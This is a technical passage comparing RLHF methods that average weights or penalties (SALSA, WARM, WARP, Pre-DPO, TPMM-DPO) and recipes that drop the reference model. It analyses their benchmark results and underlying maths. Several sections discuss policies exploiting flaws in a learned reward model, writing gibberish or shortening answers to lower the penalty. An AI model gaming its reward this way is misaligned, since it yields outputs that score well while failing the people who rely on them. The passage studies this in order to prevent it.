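Other methods also improve on these benchmarks after training on the same data. *SimPO* fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraChat-200k and then trained it on UltraFeedback with nine different preference methods. All nine beat the SFT model on Arena-Hard. DPO, for instance, raised the win rate against GPT-4-0314 from 1.3% to 10.4%, and the MT-Bench rating from 4.8 to 5.9. These results show that what a model learns from UltraFeedback carries over to the benchmark questions. They don't show what a well-tuned PPO run would have scored, because none of the nine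 methods was PPO.

Ivison and colleagues used PPO to train TÜLU 2, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, with a reward model trained on UltraFeedback. The average score across their benchmarks rose from 56.8 to 62.2, and the score for following instructions rose from 44.2 to 54.4. The model was larger and the benchmarks were different, but a ten-point gain in following instructions makes it hard to believe that ordinary PPO can't learn much from this data.

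Their settings may explain some of the difference. They used a fixed β of 0.05 and tried values down to 0.01, whereas Chegini and colleagues started standard PPO at 0.2, though these numbers aren't strictly comparable because reward models differ in scale. They also used batches of 64 answers instead of 8. They found that more than one pass over the prompts brought no benefit and occasionally made training collapse, and that more than one round of updates per batch made it unstable. The SALSA paper reports two epochs, which must mean either two passes over the prompts or two rounds of updates per batch. That could be part of why standard PPO produced gibberish at β = 0.01. If so, a more stable set-up might have given SALSA a much stronger baseline to beat.

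### Better search or better reference

Even if the gains are real, the tables can't show where they come from, because they leave out the untrained soup. If the soup already beat the SFT model 54% to 46% on Arena-Hard, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo, then averaging rather than reinforcement learning could account for most of SALSA's lead. The soup's higher rewards before training make this plausible.

The tables also lack a PPO run that both starts from the soup and uses it as the reference, which is the obvious way to use a better SFT model. Such a run would take no more compute than SALSA and would have the same ideal policy. If it did as well as SALSA, there would be no reason to start the policy anywhere else. If it did worse, that would be evidence that some distance between the start and the reference helps the search. Distance alone isn't enough, since SALSA with only the other SFT model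 as its reference lost to standard PPO.

*Pre-DPO* gives some evidence that a separate, better reference can help. Pan and colleagues trained a policy with DPO, then used it as the reference for a second DPO run that started from the original SFT model. The reference affects how much the policy learns from each preference pair, and when the two are identical at the start, every pair initially has the same weight. With Llama3.2-3B fine-tuned on UltraChat-200k, the new reference raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.5% to 12.5%, with almost no change in answer length. Running ordinary DPO for twice as long, which takes the same compute, reached only 11.0%. With the instruction-tuned version of the model, the new reference reached 39.3%, compared with 35.2% for the longer run.

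SALSA has no such control for its extra fine-tuning run. The parallel is also loose, because the better reference in *Pre-DPO* had already learned from preference data, and a soup of SFT models hasn't. With a DPO-trained reference, the best β rose by factors of 5 to 40 for three of the four models in *Pre-DPO*, while in SALSA it fell by a factor of 20. A better reference is, if anything, a reason to stay closer to it, so SALSA's small β may be due more to the KL-Hack than to the soup's quality.

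### Later work

No independent replication of SALSA seems to have appeared in the two years since its publication. *ResMerge* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites it as related work on merging models trained by reinforcement learning, but doesn't test it.

The later experiment closest to SALSA's is in *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026), which modifies iterative DPO. In each round of iterative DPO, the current policy generates new answers, a reward model sorts them into preference pairs, and the policy becomes the reference for the next round. Fu and Xue replaced that reference with an average of the policies so far. They tested this on Llama3.2-3B with 10% of the preference labels deliberately flipped, and used GPT-4.1-nano to compare the results with those of the SFT model.

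| Reference for the next round | Win rate after round 2 | Win rate after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Equal average of policies | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| Average with learned weights | 62.9% | 68.4% |

The equal average did four points better after the third round, and about two points better when each method is judged at its best round. On UltraFeedback prompts, which were outside the training distribution in this experiment, it led by six points after the third round. An averaged reference therefore helped in a second setting, with a different algorithm. But Fu and Xue averaged successive stages of one training run, while SALSA averages two separate fine-tuning runs. An average that includes earlier policies probably stays closer to the SFT model than the latest policy does, so it may have helped mainly by restraining a policy that had begun to over-optimise.

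## Averaged penalties, WARM and WARP compared with SALSA

A developer can average models at several points in RLHF. SALSA averages two SFT models to make a reference, WARM averages reward models, and WARP averages policies. The closest alternative to SALSA uses two reference models without averaging their weights. It measures the policy's divergence from each and averages the two penalties.

### Averaging the penalties instead of the weights

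Chegini and colleagues tried averaged penalties on Mistral-7B, with the objective

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{\beta}{2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{other}})\right].$$

The resulting model did no better than standard PPO, with adjusted win rates of 48.38% and 47.19% against it. The paper assigns the first figure to MT-Bench and the second to Arena-Hard, but they come from 494 and 160 comparisons respectively, so the labels are probably swapped. Neither figure differs reliably from 50%. The model had 69 wins and 85 losses in the first set of comparisons, and 20 wins and 29 losses in the second, giving a z of about 1.3 in PPO's favour in each.

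The evidence that SALSA beat the averaged penalties is better. SALSA scored 54.4% and the averaged penalties 48.4% against standard PPO on Arena-Hard (with the labels corrected). That gap is about 3.3 times its sampling error, if the two sets of judgments are independent. But the comparison seems to rest on one training run per method, and the paper doesn't give the β for the averaged penalties.

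A gap this large is odd, because the two methods are nearly the same mathematically. Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, prove that an average of KL penalties equals a single penalty against a different reference. For two references with equal weight,

$$\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_2) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{geo}}) - \log F(x),$$

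$$\pi_{\text{geo}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\pi_2(y\mid x)}}{F(x)}, \qquad F(x) = \sum_y \sqrt{\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\pi_2(y\mid x)}.$$

This follows because the average of two logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean, and $F$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Since $F$ is at most 1, $-\log F$ adds to the penalty, but it doesn't depend on the policy. The ideal policy is therefore the geometric mean of the references, reweighted by the reward. An answer needs some probability under both references to be likely under this policy. If one reference gives it a probability of 1% and the other 0.01%, the geometric mean is 0.1% before normalising.

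A soup of two similar models should be close to the same reference, though this is an inference and neither paper shows it. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then exponentiates and normalises the scores to get a probability distribution. Taking the geometric mean of two such distributions is the same as averaging their logits. If the two sets of weights are close, the logits change almost linearly along the line between them, so averaging the weights roughly averages the logits. Rame and colleagues use this first-order argument in *WARM*, where averaging the weights of two reward models gave almost the same accuracy as averaging their scores.

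The soup approximates the geometric mean one token at a time, so the methods still differ. At each token, the averaged penalty is the divergence from the geometric mean plus $-\log F$ for that token. These extra terms add up over the answer, so their total depends on how much the policy writes. In the earlier example, where the SFT models were 0.08 nats per token apart, a 300-token answer at the start of training has no divergence from one model and 24 nats from the other. The averaged penalty is 12 nats, compared with 6 for the soup. The policy can reduce the additional 6 nats only by writing less or by choosing text on which the SFT models agree, which should make the KL-Hack worse.

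At β = 0.01, though, those 6 nats would hardly matter. If Chegini and colleagues used a value that small, poor tuning or an unlucky run is a more likely explanation for the result than the extra penalty.

Averaging penalties also has an advantage, which is that the references don't have to share their pre-training. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) give a bound on how much worse an averaged model can be than its two ingredients:

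$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac12\left(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\right) \le \frac{L}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $L$ limits how sharply it can curve. For two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint the distance is small, so the possible damage is too. For unrelated models the bound is useless, and models with different architectures can't be averaged at all. Averaged penalties use only token probabilities, so any two models with the same vocabulary will do, provided there is memory for both.

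Aminian and colleagues correctly remark that SALSA "lacks theoretical guarantees", but their own guarantee for the geometric mean is of little practical use. It bounds the loss from using an estimated reward model by a term proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of preference comparisons. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.01, the constant in front is about 700,000, before multiplying by two further factors. The bound is therefore uninformative with fewer than about a million comparisons. It also doesn't show that two references are better than one.

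### WARM: averaging the reward models

WARM (Weight Averaged Reward Models) appeared in January 2024, ten months before SALSA. It leaves the reference alone and changes the reward. The procedure has three steps:

1. Start several reward models from the SFT model's weights, all with the same final scoring layer, which has already had some training on its own.
2. Train each one on the same preference data, but in a different order and with slightly different learning rates and dropout (the random switching-off of neurons during training).
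3. Average their weights and use the result as the only reward model in reinforcement learning.

The reward models can also start from different checkpoints of a single SFT run, which makes them more varied at no extra cost.

Rame and colleagues wanted to address two problems. The first is that as the policy changes, it writes answers unlike those in the preference data, which the reward model scores less reliably. Separately trained reward models make partly different mistakes on those answers, so averaging cancels some of them. The second problem is that the preference labels are noisy. The labelers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

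To study label noise, WARM deliberately reversed 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble that averaged the models' scores, and it judged new kinds of summaries more accurately. WARM explains this with a simplified two-layer network. If a fraction $p$ of training runs learns to use some feature of the text, averaging the scores gives that feature a weight proportional to $p$, whereas averaging the models' parameters gives it a weight proportional to $p^2$, because both layers must have learned it. The weight of a quirk found in 20% of runs falls from 0.2 to 0.04, while that of a feature found in 90% of runs only falls from 0.9 to 0.81. If SFT models behave the same way, a soup would lose some of the quirks of individual runs, which could be one reason its answers earned more reward in SALSA's tests.

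In the headline result, a policy trained with an average of six reward models had a 79.4% win rate against one trained with the best individual reward model. Both policies summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The first trained for 3,500 steps and the second for 3,000. The judge was PaLM-L, a large Google language model that had also produced the preference labels. Using the same model for both makes this a good test of whether the policy learned the preferences behind the labels or merely exploited the reward model, but it doesn't measure what people think of the summaries.

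Averaging ten reward models delayed the point at which the policy began to exploit its reward, but the best result was no better than with six, possibly because the four additional models were less accurate. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that all the reward models share, such as scoring long summaries too highly.

Like SALSA, WARM worked best with a smaller penalty coefficient than the ordinary method. This is easier to explain for WARM, because a more accurate reward makes a weak penalty safer. In the made-up example with three answers, halving β to 0.5 raised the probability of gibberish to 57%, because the reward model scored it at 4. If averaging reward models cut that score to 2, the ideal policy with the original reference and β at 0.5 would write the good answer 63% of the time and gibberish 2% of the time. SALSA instead has to rely on the reference to keep gibberish unlikely.

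### WARP: averaging the policies

WARP (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies) averages weights three times in each round of training. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues presented it in *WARP* (June 2024) as the policy counterpart to WARM, which averages the weights of reward models.

**A moving reference.** The policy starts from the SFT model, and so does the reference. After every training step, the reference shifts slightly towards the current policy:

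$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{ema}} + \mu\,\theta_{\text{policy}}.$$

With the usual setting of $\mu = 0.01$, the SFT model's share of the reference falls to 37% after 100 steps and below 1% after 500. From then on, the penalty mostly limits how far the policy can move from its own recent versions, and no longer stops it from gradually moving away from the SFT model.

**A merged policy.** Two or more policies train separately from the same starting point, each with its own moving reference, and see the prompts in different orders. WARP then merges them by spherical interpolation. Call the changes that training made to the weights $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. For two changes of the same length, with an angle $\Omega$ between them, an equal merge is

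$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2\cos(\Omega/2)}.$$

The code does this separately for each layer. A plain average would divide by 2 instead. The changes were almost perpendicular, so a plain average keeps only about 71% of their length and partly undoes the training. Spherical interpolation keeps the full length, and it gave higher rewards than a plain average, with slightly more KL divergence. SALSA uses a plain average, so if its SFT runs also moved in nearly perpendicular directions, the soup is about 30% closer to the pre-trained model than either SFT model is.

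**A step back towards the start.** WARP then averages the merged policy with the weights from which the round began:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}}.$$

The usual $\eta$ is 0.3, which keeps 30% of the change in the weights. The KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the weights, so this may leave only about 9% of the divergence. Ramé and colleagues found that the divergence did fall proportionally faster than the reward. The resulting model becomes the starting point for the next round.

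The WARP experiments used Gemma 7B and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Their comparison of references is the part closest to SALSA. With the SFT model as a fixed reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 with β at 0.1 and about −0.46 with β at 0.01. Without any penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the policy was 200 nats from the SFT model after about 1,000 steps. The moving reference, with β at 0.1, reached higher rewards than either fixed reference. At low divergence it matched the fixed reference with β at 0.01, and at higher divergence it earned higher rewards.

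These rewards come from the same reward model that trained the policies, and no larger one was available to check them. The comparisons with other models are more independent. Judges scored pairs of answers on a scale where 0.5 means slightly better and 1 means better. The model trained with only the moving reference scored 0.07 against Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model, while Google's Gemma 7B 1.1 release scored about the same, at 0.08. One full round of WARP scored 0.13 and three rounds scored 0.18, after which the results stopped improving. So most of the advantage over Gemma 1.1 came after the merging steps and further rounds.

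After three rounds, WARP also scored 66.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 55.6% for Gemma 1.1. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored only about one point higher. Gemma 1.1 was trained differently, so these gains aren't necessarily due to averaging. Three rounds with two policies each take 46,000 training steps, about five times the 9,000 of the single run, and the comparison with Mixtral doesn't include a single run of that length.

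### Choosing between the three

Chegini and colleagues cite neither WARM nor WARP, so the comparison below isn't theirs.

| | SALSA | WARM | WARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models averaged | Two SFT models | Several reward models, six in the main result | The policy's past versions; separately trained policies; the merged policy and its starting point |
| When | Before reinforcement learning | Before reinforcement learning | During each round and at the end of it |
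| Term of the objective that changes | KL penalty | Reward | KL penalty; the merge and the step back happen outside the objective |
| Does the reference move? | No | No | Yes, at every step |
| Extra training | One SFT run | Five more reward models for an average of six | Five more reinforcement learning runs for three rounds of two policies |
| Main evidence | About 54% against standard PPO on Arena-Hard | 79.4% against a policy with a single reward model, on summaries | More reward at the same KL divergence; 66.8% on GSM8K, against 55.6% for Gemma 1.1 |

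The win rates aren't comparable between columns because the tasks, judges and opponents all differed. SALSA's figure also includes many ties, which pull it towards 50%.

The choice between these methods depends mostly on what is going wrong. If the reward model's score keeps rising while independent judges like the answers less, the problem is the reward model, which WARM addresses. Reward models are often smaller than the policy, as they were in the WARM experiments, so training several can take relatively little compute. If the policy's output stays readable but hardly improves on the SFT model's, the penalty may be too strong. Lowering β is the simplest change to try first. If that isn't enough, SALSA needs one more SFT run, while WARP needs several RL runs, and RL is the stage that takes the most compute.

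WARM and SALSA would be easy to combine, since WARM changes only the reward and SALSA changes only the reference. Combining WARP with SALSA would be harder because both set the reference. WARP's moving reference could start as the soup, but at the usual update rate almost none of the soup would be left after 500 steps. It would make more sense to start WARP's policy from the soup, because WARP moves the policy back towards its starting point at the end of each round.

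### Moving references and training without one

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also averages two penalties, but gets a much better result than Chegini and colleagues did. One penalty measures divergence from the original SFT model $\pi_0$, and the other from the current policy $\pi_t$, which changes during training. With weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, the effective reference is again a geometric mean, now proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$.

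They tested this on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset and had Qwen2-72B-Instruct judge 1,000 test samples. The averaged penalties won 58.52% of comparisons with standard PPO, and 60.39% when they also kept PPO's usual clipping, which limits the size of each update. Both versions also earned more reward than standard PPO at the same KL divergence.

The difference from SALSA's failed ablation is probably in the second reference. Another SFT model has learned nothing about the reward, whereas the current policy has. But the moving part of this reference doesn't change where training ends up, at least in theory. If the policy settles down, $\pi$ and $\pi_t$ become equal, and the ideal-policy formula reduces to

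$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(\alpha\beta)}.$$

This is the target of ordinary RLHF with the fixed SFT reference and a penalty coefficient of $\alpha\beta$. The benefit must therefore come from a smaller effective coefficient, a better route to the target, or both. WARP's moving reference, by contrast, has no permanent link to the SFT model. Once the reference catches up with the policy, the penalty disappears, and only the length of the run and the step back limit how far the policy moves from the SFT model.

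Other developers have dropped the reference. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL penalty for models that learn to write long chains of reasoning. The paper argues that these models have to move far from their starting point anyway. The reward is also harder to exploit, because an answer to a mathematics problem scores 1 if it matches the known solution and −1 if it doesn't. Trained with DAPO, Qwen2.5-32B scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for the baseline algorithm. The paper credits that gain to other changes, such as better handling of overlong answers, and doesn't measure the effect of removing the penalty.

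TMax, a 2026 recipe for training models to use a computer's command line, provides a more direct test. According to Lambert, who worked on it, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final version omits the penalty. The main source of instability was a mismatch between the model that generates the text and the slightly different version that the algorithm updates. This mismatch grew worse in tasks with more than ten turns. Recent methods deal with it by ignoring tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions, which doesn't require a reference model.

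Reinforcement learning also keeps a model fairly close to its starting point without an explicit penalty. Lambert cites experiments in which training on the model's own answers tended to find policies with little KL divergence from the original, among the many that could solve a new task. That may be enough when a program can check the answers, but even a nearby policy can exploit the mistakes of a learned reward model. Open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, still includes a fixed reference, with a constant β of 0.05.
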